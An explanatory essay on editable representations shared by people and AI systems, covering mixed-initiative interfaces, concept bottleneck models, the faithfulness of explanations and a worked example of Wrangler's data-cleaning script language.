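# Shared representations that humans can edit to remove inconsistencies in AI systems: design, benefits and limits

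## Where the idea of a shared representation comes from

A shared representation is a description of a task, decision or piece of knowledge that an AI system computes with and that a person can read and edit in the same form. It lets people correct the system partway through its work instead of only accepting or rejecting the finished output. The idea developed in research on human-computer interaction, and researchers who study the internals of neural networks have since pursued their own version.

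A search box that completes queries is probably the most familiar example of a shared representation. Someone types "how to rem" and the program lists whole queries, such as "how to remove wallpaper". The person can pick one, pick one and change the last word, or ignore the list and keep typing, so a bad suggestion takes only a moment to read and dismiss. *Predictive Interaction*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Jeffrey Heer, splits the exchange into steps: the person types, the program predicts, and the person picks. The person guides the program by typing and decides the result by picking. This works smoothly because input and output are both text, which lets the person and the program take over from each other at any letter.

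Even here, the arrangement limits what the user can change. *From Automation to Symmation*, a classroom ethnography, describes a pupil called Mara who had to find out how ethics differs from morality. Google's completions did not seem to match what she was looking for, and she deleted her words several times and began again. She could edit the text in the search box, but not whatever in Google's system had ranked those completions above others.

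Most tasks are also harder to share than typing. A person tidies a table of addresses by clicking and dragging, and a program can't complete a half-made click the way it completes a half-typed word in a search box. The person and the program therefore need something else that both can work on. Heer uses a domain-specific language, a small formal language made for one kind of task, with statements like "split this column at the comma". The program turns the person's clicks into candidate statements, and the person reads them, picks one and edits it if necessary.

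### Models, networks and activations

Here, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer has fitted to examples. Programmers choose the general form of the calculation, and the fitting, called training, sets the numbers. For example, a model behind a search box might take the letters typed so far and return a probability for each possible continuation.

A neural network is a model that consists of many small units, usually in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function:

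a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is often a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and a constant of zero, the unit's output, called its activation, is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until someone retrains the network, while the activations change with each input.

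An internal representation is the form in which a system holds information between its input and its output. In a neural network, this is a pattern of activations. When a language model processes a sentence about fishing from a bank, some pattern among thousands of activations may distinguish the riverside from the financial institution, but no programmer decided which numbers would encode that distinction, and a person who prints them sees only a long list of decimals. A table-cleaning program may also hold an internal representation between the user's click and the finished table, such as the line "split this column at the comma", which anyone who knows the program's small command language can read.

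### Dividing the labour

The question of how much work to leave to the machine is about as old as machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel believed that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on the subject. A year later, he argued that where accuracy was essential, the only prospect was for people and machines to translate together (Bar-Hillel, 1953).

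By the end of 1958, machine translation had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, many of them aiming at full automation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that full automation was incompatible with high quality, so anyone who needed high quality would need a person to post-edit, or correct, the machine's output. The main problem was then to find the "region of optimality" among the possible divisions of labour between person and machine. He expected people to keep shifting work to the machine as machine time became cheaper and human time more expensive, but he saw no good reason to think they could shift all of it.

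One of Bar-Hillel's examples is the full stop. A translation program has to know whether it ends a sentence or has another function. For the machines of the day, this could be a complex and costly decision. A typist who barely knew the source language could make it almost instantly while keying in the text, so Bar-Hillel gave the job to the typist. He also noted that retyping Russian text for the machine might cost a quarter of a cent per word or more, when human translation cost one to three cents per word in total.

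Bar-Hillel's view of how machine translation should fall short mattered more for what came later. He thought it dangerous to aim, as many groups did, for smooth, complete text that would be right about 95% of the time, because smooth text gives the reader few cues that a sentence is wrong. He preferred output that was sometimes rough and that offered the post-editor several renderings to choose from, as many as a person could take in without confusion. The machine was never to choose a word merely because it was more frequent than another. In effect, he was asking for a partly finished translation that showed its unresolved choices so that a person could settle them.

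Bar-Hillel thought he could almost prove that fully automatic, high-quality translation could never be achieved, but present systems translate a great deal of ordinary text well with no human help. His warning about smoothness has proved more accurate than this forecast. It applies more strongly to today's fluent models than to the machines of 1960, which he doubted could write smoothly.

Interface designers also worked on this problem. In the 1990s, some built "agents", programs that watch what a user does and act on the user's behalf. Others worked on direct manipulation, meaning better ways for people to do things themselves with buttons, menus and objects on the screen. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed combining the two. In a mixed-initiative system, the person and the program can each propose the next step.

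Horvitz, then at Microsoft Research, set out twelve principles. Several concern when a program should act, given its uncertainty about what the user wants, where the user's attention is, and the consequences of a wrong guess. One is that a program should do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. The ninth, which comes closest to the idea of a shared representation, is that designers should assume users will often want to complete or refine what the program has produced.

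Horvitz's test system, LookOut, worked on top of Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, a model trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. If LookOut went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the text, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If it could not find an exact time, it showed the likely week. Horvitz pointed out that even a wrong guess left the user in roughly the right part of the calendar.

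Horvitz also gave the rule for acting a mathematical form. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Let B be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user does want it, and let C be the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected value when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which puts the threshold at

p* = C / (B + C)

Suppose a welcome draft is worth 0.6 and an unwelcome one costs 0.2. The program should then act once p passes 0.25. If the user can throw away a bad draft with one keystroke, so that C drops to 0.05, the threshold falls to about 0.08. Easy correction therefore does more than repair mistakes, since it also makes it reasonable for a program to offer help on much weaker evidence. (LookOut had a middle course as well. At lower levels of confidence it asked first.)

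The calendar entry was a shared representation for scheduling, as text is for a search box. LookOut could write an entry, the user could rewrite it, and Outlook handled both versions the same way. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Horvitz (2007) later described mutual understanding as the field's core difficulty. People who work together have to agree on what they are doing, why, and who does which part when. A calendar entry covers very little of this, because it records the appointment but not why LookOut inferred that the user wanted one.

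### Heer's case for sharing

Heer (2019), in *Agency plus Automation*, made shared representations into a named design strategy. He complained that enthusiasts for full automation overlooked the human labour behind supposedly automatic services and passed up promising systems that enrich people's intellectual work without replacing it. His case studies are three tools that he and his colleagues built. The person and the program both write a data-cleaning script in Wrangler, a description of a chart in Voyager, and a translation in Predictive Translation Memory. Each tool combines the shared representation with a model that predicts what the person might do next.

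Heer's slides for a later talk, *Agency + Automation*, list problems with both automation and the people who use it, and present Bar-Hillel's search for the best division of labour as a challenge for designers. Automated methods may be inaccurate or biased, and poor models do harm when people use them in the world. People who rely on automation may stop engaging critically and lose their expertise. One Voyager user liked the suggested charts but added, "I start thinking less."

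Some experimental evidence supports a milder form of this worry. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) compared image captions that people wrote with different kinds of predictive text. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. The suggestions also sped up writing, though less for fast typists. Shorter captions are not necessarily worse, and the finding is about word choice, not lasting loss of skill. Still, the suggestions shaped what people wrote even though they were free to change every word.

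Leaving everything to the person also causes problems. Heer lists ambiguity of intent, scale, cognitive biases and mistakes, and the lack of a global view, which leads people to give too much weight to what is in front of them. On ambiguity, Heer, Hellerstein and Kandel, in *Predictive Interaction for Data Transformation*, distinguish people who do not know how to do something from people who do not yet know what they want done. An interface that demands exact instructions fails both groups. The three researchers regard uncertainty about what to do as often desirable, since exploring data means working without a fixed goal.

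A task language helps with several of these difficulties. The program can respond to a vague gesture with a short list of exact statements, so the person only has to recognise the right one. The person sees a statement and a preview of its effect before adopting it, and so has a chance to catch an inaccurate prediction. Once the statement is right, the computer can apply it to a million rows. Heer and colleagues add that the language should be small, which gives the program fewer candidates to search and the person fewer to tell apart. The language also serves as a fallback, because an expert who gets only bad suggestions can type the statement directly.

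However, somebody has to design the shared language, and Heer's slides on predictive interaction list development costs among the open problems. The language has to be expressive enough for the task but small enough to learn, and making it more expressive usually makes it harder to learn. It also does little about bias or fading expertise, since a person may accept the top suggestion every time without reading the script, however readable it is.

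That weakness matters more as the programs take on longer jobs. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report on people who oversee AI agents, recommends practical controls for configuring and constraining an agent before it starts work. It also says organisations should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and domain expertise to intervene meaningfully, none of which a readable, editable description provides.

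### Two lines of work

Heer's systems and later ones based on them belong to a line of work in which designers write the shared language themselves. A model makes suggestions in that language, but users can't see how it arrived at them. They would see the same list of statements whether the model was a neural network or a handful of counting rules. Like Mara, they have no access to the ranking, though they can edit something much richer than a text box.

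In the other line of work, researchers examine or reshape what a network has learned. Some look for patterns of activations that match concepts a person would recognise, then change those activations and see what the network does. Others build concept bottleneck models, networks whose answers have to pass through named concepts that a person can correct. The two lines sometimes overlap. The researcher who publishes as thesephist, for example, wants to combine what neural networks learn with ideas from interaction design to make new notations that people could use alongside written language or instead of it.

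"Internal representation" means different things in the two lines of work, which causes a lot of confusion. Interface designers usually mean the script, the chart description or the calendar entry, which is inside the system but outside the model. Researchers who study neural networks mean the activations inside the model. Editing a script has a predictable effect because the computer runs the script as written, but the model that produced the faulty line is unchanged and may well produce it again. An edit to an activation does change the model's own computation, but researchers have had to infer what that activation represents, and they may have inferred it wrongly.

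## What counts as an inconsistency, and what an edit must do to remove it

People edit a shared representation when something in it conflicts with something else. There are four kinds of conflict, some much easier to notice than others.

An internal contradiction is a conflict between two parts of the representation. If a model scores an X-ray 0.9 for "fracture" and 0.8 for "bone intact", the scores can't both be right. A program can detect this without the X-ray, as long as someone has specified that the two labels exclude each other.

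A factual conflict is one between the representation and what the person knows. Scores of 0.9 for "fracture" and 0.1 for "bone intact" are consistent with each other, but the doctor may see that the bone is intact.

A mismatch of meaning occurs when the person and the system use the same word for different things. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, describe a client who wants a poster to be more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The client imagines bold shapes and little text, but the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons, which also fit the request. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves, which nobody would notice as long as the wolves stood in snow.

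A representation is unfaithful when it differs from what the system computes. For example, a loan program might display "income too low" when it rejected the applicant because of their postcode. A reader could not detect this from the displayed reason alone.

One kind of inconsistency is easy to mistake for another. If a model gives a husky in the snow a "wolf" score of 0.9, the error looks like a factual conflict, and a person can set the score to zero. But the next husky in the snow will get the same score, because the edit doesn't change what the "wolf" score measures.

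### Five conditions for a successful edit

An edit removes an inconsistency if it ends the conflict both in the representation and in what the system goes on to compute. This requires that:

1. the person can read the representation;
2. the person can write to it;
3. the system uses it in reaching its output;
4. related parts change with it;
5. the person can see the effect.

An edit can work without anyone seeing its effect, but then the person can't tell whether it worked. People can also easily overlook that related parts need to change. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that changing a poster's lettering from formal to playful may also call for different spacing and imagery.

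### Correcting an X-ray score

*Concept Bottleneck Models*, the 2020 paper that gave these models their name, describes a radiologist who disagrees with one of a model's predicted concepts, replaces it, and sees how the prediction responds. Take the X-ray with the contradictory scores, and suppose that the model computes the probability that the patient needs a cast as

answer = (1 + fracture − bone intact) / 2

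The answer is then 0.55, and the model recommends a cast for anything above 0.5. The doctor sees no break and sets "fracture" to 0. The effect of this edit depends on which other numbers change with it.

| What follows the edit | Fracture | Bone intact | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the edit) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Second score and answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second score only | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
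| Neither | 0 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

If both the "bone intact" score and the answer update after the edit, the contradiction disappears and so does the recommendation. If only the answer updates, the result is nearly as good, but partly by luck, because the 0.8 for "bone intact" already supported the right answer. Had the doctor been sure of a break and set "fracture" to 1, leaving "bone intact" at 0.8 would have made the contradiction worse and kept the answer at 0.6 instead of 1. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting one concept in a standard model leaves the others unchanged.

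If the edit changes the second score but not the recommendation, the scores look correct but the model still recommends a cast. The edit has then replaced a visible contradiction with an unfaithful representation, which is arguably worse. If neither the second score nor the recommendation changes, the edit has altered the display but not the model. In both cases the unchanged recommendation is the only clue that something is wrong, so a doctor who looks only at the scores will miss the problem.

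Moving one score towards the truth always helps in this small model, but it may not when there are more concepts. Two wrong scores can push the answer in opposite directions and roughly cancel out, so correcting only one leaves the other unopposed. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) therefore proposes a requirement called monotonicity, under which correcting one more concept should not increase the model's expected error.

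A model could meet that requirement by ignoring corrections altogether. For this reason Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, count the harm and the gain from corrections separately:

error after correction = error before + harm − gain

One study compared two ways of training models to accept corrections on breast ultrasound images, one aimed at the average correction and the other at the worst case. Both started from the same uncorrected predictions, and worst-case training reduced the harm but lost more of the gain in all 21 comparisons. Low harm alone is therefore poor evidence that a model makes good use of corrections.

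The doctor may also be wrong, for example by missing a hairline break. If everything follows the edit, the scores agree with each other, with the answer and with the doctor, but the patient goes home with a broken bone. The edit has removed the inconsistency but made the answer worse. It has also hidden the original contradiction, which was a good reason to look again.

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested the effect of deliberately wrong corrections. Models trained on clean labels tolerated a few with little loss of accuracy, but when the training labels were noisy, even slight errors in the corrections reduced accuracy much more. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found signs that people reject a model's correct answers when the concepts it displays are wrong, and that letting them edit the concepts may reduce this.

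Even a successful edit normally applies to only one X-ray. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory that reuses a person's corrections on similar new cases, but it would reuse a mistaken correction as readily as a good one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

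An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights because sensible-looking ones would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model.

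This leaves indirect tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently has failed.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so erasing the supposedly important words should change the answer.

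None of these is certain. For instance, two programs can add a column of figures in different orders and always get the same total. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests of natural language explanations only check whether a model's outputs agree with each other. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They prefer to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks or kinds of input.

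An editable representation allows a more direct test, in which researchers change one entry and check whether the output changes as it should. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues for checks of this type on a method that turns a model's activations into sentences. A sentence about the model deciding to soften bad news may be very plausible and still unfaithful, so researchers need to derive predictions from it that could fail when they intervene. Passing such a test shows that the system uses the entry, but the system may also use other information, and the entry may carry information that its name doesn't suggest.

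### Four borderline cases

A heat map colours the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. It can help someone notice an inconsistency, but repainting it doesn't change the model. It can also be hard to interpret. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a red sports car. A heat map that highlights the car doesn't show whether the model responded to "car", "red" or "sporty".

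Rewording a prompt changes the input, but the person still has to guess what the representation contains. A client who asks for a "less childish" poster may fix one feature, miss the real mismatch or spoil something that was fine. If the system instead listed attributes, such as bright colours and rounded letters, and built the poster from that list, the client could edit the list. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, make a similar distinction for images of skin. A user can correct the model's score for "dots", or digitally enhance the dots in the image until the model detects them. Both might produce the right diagnosis, but only the first changes the representation directly.

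Correcting an output usually comes too late to count as an edit. A doctor who crosses out "fracture" in a finished report corrects the report but doesn't change the model's scores. But one program's output may be another program's representation, as LookOut's draft appointments were for Outlook.

An explanation that a program writes after the decision is the most misleading case, because it can look just like a shared representation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. Its prose may be excellent, but nothing guarantees that it describes what the model did. Rewriting the explanation can improve the rationale, but the decision stays the same. The explanation would become a shared representation only if the system had to decide again from the edited text.

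### The name transfer game

Marconato and colleagues use what they call a name transfer game to explain how we could tell whether a person and a machine mean the same thing by a word such as "colour". The person has a set of knobs, each controlling one property of an object, such as its colour or size. The machine takes the object as input and displays its internal representation, which we can picture as a row of dials. The person turns the size knob and watches the dials. If it becomes clear which dial tracks size, the person can name that dial "size".

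In the simplest version, where each property can change independently, the researchers write each dial's reading as

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gₖ, Nⱼ)

Here Mⱼ is the reading on dial j, Gₖ is the one property it tracks, Nⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ is the function that turns the property into a reading. The names transfer if each dial responds only to its own property and its average reading either always rises or always falls as that property increases.

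The first requirement is equivalent to disentanglement, a property that researchers often associate with interpretable representations. Marconato and colleagues show that disentanglement isn't enough to make a representation interpretable. For example, a dial that responds only to an object's size might read 3, 9, 1 and 6 as the object grows. The dial would be perfectly disentangled, but no one could use it to predict anything.

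Many concepts also influence each other. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so turning the temperature knob should move both dials. But in the game, changes pass from the world to the dials, while an edit starts at a dial. The researchers give an example in which the temperature and colour dials both track the right properties, but the machine has no internal link between them. If someone sets the temperature dial by hand, the colour dial doesn't move, just like the stuck "bone intact" score. A person may therefore read a representation correctly but be unable to edit it reliably. Editing needs a further match, called a causal abstraction, in which changing a concept has corresponding effects in the person's picture of the world and in the machine's.

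The account also explains why a mismatch of meaning and unfaithfulness are separate problems. Meaning is shared when the displayed concepts match the person's own, and the display is faithful when those concepts accurately describe the model's internal state. A list of concepts can therefore match a doctor's perfectly and still misdescribe the model.

This is all theoretical, and the paper reports no experiment with people. It also acknowledges that existing measures don't suit concepts that influence each other, which are the hardest to edit.

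### Concepts before values

Mismatched concepts may matter for more than single edits. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that an AI system can't reliably learn what people value without modelling the concepts they use. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

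The standard method for inferring goals from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, also assumes that people plan with an accurate picture of the world. It estimates P(R | ζ), the probability that a person has goals R given their path ζ. Rane and colleagues instead estimate P(R, T̃ | ζ), where T̃ is the person's own, possibly simplified, picture of the world. They also derive a limit on how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring the difference between that picture and an accurate one. The limit grows with γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on future rewards, so it is about 110 times higher at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9.

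The researchers tested both methods on simulated mazes with shortcuts that some walkers failed to notice. When a walker wanted a goal that was usually reachable only by a shortcut, the standard method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% got this case right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three scenarios. People's judgements correlated with the joint method at 0.97 and with the standard one at 0.76, though these figures are based on only four scenarios.

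The experiment shows that an observer who ignores what people have noticed can misread what they want, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title. Alice's problem is arguably a missing fact rather than a different concept of "building". The successful method also inferred concepts and goals together, so "prerequisite" shouldn't mean that one must be settled before work on the other begins.

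People disagree about concepts too. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues concede this for "love" and "democracy" but argue that people share enough experience and language to talk their differences through. People also disagree about much more ordinary concepts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, two of the researchers independently labelled the study's examples and agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for phishing emails. Of the ten datasets most often used for concept bottleneck models, Skirzyński and colleagues mark eight as having subjective concepts. Even "AI alignment" has several meanings, and according to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), these hide disagreements about values.

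Subramonyam and colleagues argue that collaborators don't need identical concepts, only ones close enough for the task. Marconato and colleagues define shared meaning relative to a particular person, since a doctor and a patient need different vocabularies. Both approaches work well for one person and one system. They help less when several people edit the same representation, because changing "suspicious email" to match one person's meaning may move it further from another's. Lai and colleagues had two specialists label their ultrasound images independently and a senior reader settle every disagreement, which produced a single set of labels without requiring the specialists to agree.

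## A data-cleaning script that person and program both write

In Wrangler, the data-cleaning tool among Heer's case studies, the shared representation consists of statements such as "delete every empty row". Such a statement leaves much less room for argument than the question of what makes an email suspicious, because a computer runs it the same way whoever wrote it.

Data wrangling means getting data into a form that other software can use. It can involve splitting addresses into columns, filling gaps, correcting misspelt names or combining files. *Wrangler* (Kandel, Paepcke and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate that cleaning takes up to 80% of development time in data warehousing, which means building large central stores of data.

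Many people do this by hand in a spreadsheet. Someone who types over a wrong cell leaves the new value but usually no trace of the old one or of the reason for the change, so a colleague has nothing to check. And when next month's file arrives with the same faults, somebody has to make all the same edits again. A script in a language such as Python avoids both problems, but only for people who can program. Kandel and colleagues wanted a tool that would produce a clean table together with a description of every change, which people could read, edit and run again. (Whether colleagues would ever see the description is another matter. Kandel, Paepcke and Hellerstein (2012) found that company analysts seldom shared their scripts.)

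### The language, on a small table

Each statement in Wrangler's language performs one operation on a table. Some statements split, extract or delete values and rows. Others fill empty cells from their neighbours, look values up in a second table, sort rows, add up values, or name columns. "Fold" turns several columns into a longer list of labelled values, and "unfold" does the reverse. The language has about a dozen common operations, and most take a selection of rows, columns or text as input.

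The 2011 paper follows an analyst who is cleaning US crime figures. Cut down to two states and two years, her file looks like this:

```
Year,Property_crime_rate
Reported crime in Alaska

2004,3370.9
2005,3615

Reported crime in Arizona

2004,5073.3
2005,4827
```

When she pastes it in, Wrangler recognises the format and writes the first three lines of the script itself. In slightly plainer words than Wrangler's own, they are:

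```
1  split the text into rows at line breaks
2  split the rows into columns at commas
3  use the first row as column names
```

She clicks on two of the empty rows. Wrangler suggests one statement that deletes only those two and another that deletes all empty rows, and she picks the second.

```
4  delete all empty rows
```

Next she needs the state names in their own column, so she selects "Alaska". Wrangler first suggests extracting a fixed stretch of six characters, which would turn Arizona into "Arizon". She selects "Arizona" as well, and Wrangler now suggests extracting whatever follows "in ". She accepts this and names the new column.

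```
5  copy the text after "in " from Year to a new column
6  name the new column State
```

The new column has a name beside each heading and is otherwise empty. A grey bar above it shows the share of missing values. She clicks the bar, and Wrangler offers ways to fill the gaps.

```
7  fill empty cells in State from the cell above
```

| Year | State | Property crime rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crime in Alaska | Alaska | |
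| 2004 | Alaska | 3370.9 |
| 2005 | Alaska | 3615 |
| Reported crime in Arizona | Arizona | |
| 2004 | Arizona | 5073.3 |
| 2005 | Arizona | 4827 |

A red bar above "Year" shows that some of its values are not numbers. These are the old headings, which she no longer needs. She selects the words "Reported crime in", but Wrangler suggests only splitting, extracting and cutting text. She chooses "delete" from a menu, and the right statement moves up the list.

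```
8  delete rows where Year starts with "Reported crime in"
```

The table is now fit for a database. To draw a chart in Excel, she also wants one column per year, so she selects the year and crime-rate columns and accepts an unfold.

```
9  make a column for each Year and fill it with the crime rates
```

| State | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 3370.9 | 3615 |
| Arizona | 5073.3 | 4827 |

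She can save this table or export the script as code, in which line 5 becomes `extract('Year').on(/.*/).after(/in /)`. The order of the lines matters because if she swapped lines 7 and 8, the script would delete the only rows that contain state names before copying those names down, leaving the State column empty.

### How a selection becomes a list of suggestions

Kandel and colleagues originally hoped to give every statement its own gesture but found no natural way to do it. Selecting "Alaska" could mean extracting the word, cutting it out or splitting the cell around it. They noticed that each gesture had only a few likely meanings, so they had Wrangler list these, with the most likely first.

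Wrangler first infers what the selection might refer to. For "Alaska", it generates several text patterns, such as "characters 18 to 24" and "the word Alaska", along with possible choices of rows and columns. It then combines these with every operation that can use them, which may produce hundreds of statements, and discards some as implausible. For example, it won't suggest unfolding a column that contains many different numbers, because the resulting table would have far too many columns.

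The ranking favours statements that are hard to write by hand, such as those with text patterns, over ones that a person can easily adjust. It also favours settings common in the researchers' own cleaning scripts and gives a lower rank to repeats of an operation already on the list. The researchers wrote all these rules by hand and left machine learning for future work.

The person can correct a wrong guess by selecting a second example, as the analyst did with "Arizona". Two or three well-chosen examples are usually enough. The person can also edit the suggestion itself, which appears as a short sentence with its settings in bold. Clicking "above" in line 7, for instance, would open a menu of directions. Wrangler also translates its text patterns into words, so that the code `\d+` becomes "number".

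Before accepting a statement, the person sees a preview in the table, with rows that would be deleted in red and extracted text in yellow. For folds and unfolds, Wrangler displays a second table and uses matching colours to show where each value would go.

Every accepted statement goes into a history, where the person can edit it, switch it off or add a note explaining it. Wrangler then reruns the script, and any later line that no longer works turns red and shows an error message. The script therefore meets all five conditions for a successful edit: people can read it, they can write to it, the computer runs it as written, later steps follow from earlier ones, and the person sees the result.

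### Predictive interaction

Heer and colleagues generalized this design into a scheme called predictive interaction. They describe conventional programming as drafting a script, testing it on a little data and inspecting the output. In predictive interaction, the person points at something in the data, the program predicts statements in the task language, and the person previews them, adjusts one if necessary and confirms it. Each round adds a statement to the script.

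This differs from visual tools such as Tableau, in which people build a database query by dragging column names around the screen. Such tools are easier to learn than a query language, but every gesture still has to specify the query exactly. Predictive interaction accepts a vague gesture and lets the person settle its meaning afterwards. Heer and colleagues express the scheme as a chain of functions, which in simpler words is

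writing a statement = compile ∘ choose ∘ predict ∘ point ∘ display

The steps run from right to left, and compiling turns the chosen statement into code. Together, they must produce the same result as typing the statement directly.

Because people choose from a list, the language has to be easy to read as well as to write. The researchers learned this at Trifacta, the company that sold a commercial version of Wrangler. An early prototype listed its suggestions as regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, and even experienced programmers had trouble choosing between them quickly and accurately. The team replaced the notation with one built from words such as "before" and "after". *Is spreadsheet syntax better than numeric indexing for cell selection?* (2025) also suggests that notation matters. In its experiment, students made fewer mistakes reading and writing code, and wrote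 it faster, when the code referred to cells in spreadsheet style instead of by number.

### Wrangler against Excel

Kandel and colleagues tested Wrangler on 12 graduate students and professionals who worked with data. None had used it before, and each had a ten-minute tutorial. Their median rating of their own Excel experience was 5 out of 10. They did three tasks in both programs, using tables of at most 30 rows and four columns:

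- extracting prices and numbers of bedrooms from housing adverts;
- filling gaps in farm statistics with the latest earlier value;
- turning a list of monthly house prices into a grid with one row per year.

In every task, the median time with Wrangler was at most half the median time with Excel. In the draft submitted for review, the difference was statistically significant for extracting and filling. The difference for reshaping became significant only after the researchers excluded the four people with the least Excel experience (p = 0.24 with them included). Heer's later slides in *Interactive Data Analysis* give p < 0.001 for the overall comparison.

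When people reshaped data, Wrangler accounted for seven of the ten fastest times but also three of the four slowest. People who didn't understand the operation they needed could move cells by hand in Excel, but not in Wrangler. A few Wrangler users needed an unfold but filtered the suggestions to show only folds, then kept searching a list that could not contain the right operation.

The gains are large for such small tables, which people can easily fix by hand, and Wrangler's advantage should grow with file size. The draft reports times but no error rates, so the study is better evidence that Wrangler saves time than that it prevents mistakes. Heer and colleagues also mention tenfold gains among experienced users, but that figure comes from Trifacta's own page about its customers.

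### Suggestions that nobody asked for

In the same year, Guo, Kandel and colleagues, in *Proactive Wrangling*, addressed the problem of people who did not know what to do next. Their version of Wrangler made suggestions before the person had selected anything, which meant that it needed some general idea of a clean table. The researchers supplied one as a score:

S = (1 − H) + (E + D) / (R × C)

Here E is the number of empty cells, D is the number of delimiters (commas, colons, tabs and vertical bars), and R and C are the numbers of rows and columns. H measures how uniform the columns are. For each column, the program squares the share of each data type and adds up the squares, and H is the average of these sums over all columns. A column with three numbers and a date gets 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If the only other column contains only names, that column gets 1, so H is 0.8125. With no empty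 cells or delimiters, the table's score is 0.1875, on a scale where lower is better and zero is perfect.

The program tries a limited set of statements and suggests those that improve the score most. The score doesn't account for lost data, so deleting everything except one tidy cell would give a perfect score of zero. Guo and colleagues prevented this by restricting deletions to empty columns and to rows that are at least 75% empty.

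They then cleaned 20 varied data sets themselves and compared the program's suggestions with ideal scripts they had written by hand. The program suggested 39 of the 73 steps (53%) without prompting. Its top suggestion was the best one in 30 of those 39 cases (77%), or about 41% of all steps. These suggestions were enough to clean six of the tables, but five others got no useful suggestions, mostly because cleaning them required parsing text inside cells. This was close to a best case, since the people choosing had designed the system and knew what the finished table should look like.

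A test with 16 students, all with some programming experience, was much less encouraging. They were no faster with the unrequested suggestions than without them. On average they used 1.16 unrequested suggestions per task, compared with 4.9 suggestions that followed a selection. Five students never previewed an unrequested suggestion. Seven previewed a useful one and dismissed it, but soon afterwards made a selection and accepted the same statement. One student ignored the unfold he needed when it was the only unrequested suggestion shown, then spent 86 seconds selecting columns and trying folds and unfolds before he found it.

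Guo and colleagues offer three explanations. Some students didn't notice the suggestions. Others wanted to stay in charge, and said they disliked pop-up helpers such as the paper clip in Microsoft Office. Students may also have known too little about data cleaning to recognise a good suggestion, in which case unrequested help would suit experts better than the novices it was meant for.

Halfway through the study, the researchers began adding the top three unrequested suggestions to the list that appeared after a selection. Seven of the last eight students used at least one, compared with four of the first eight. The groups are very small, but the pattern fits the students' remarks about control. It also qualifies Horvitz's argument that programs can offer help on weaker evidence when a bad guess is easy to dismiss, because these suggestions were very easy to dismiss and people dismissed the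 good ones too.

### What the script catches and what it misses

Wrangler is good at exposing conflicts within the data. It gives each column the data type that fits more than half of its non-missing values, then shows exceptions in red, missing values in grey, and values of the right type but the wrong kind, such as a six-digit US postcode, in yellow. The person still decides how to handle them. If most of a column is faulty, Wrangler will flag the correct values.

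The design also helps the analyst catch conflicts between what she wants and what the script does. For example, she could see "Arizon" in the preview before it got into her table. The script she reads is almost guaranteed to match what the computer does, because the computer runs the statements shown on the screen. Kandel and colleagues added some redundant operations to the language so that each suggestion would correspond to exactly one line of the exported code.

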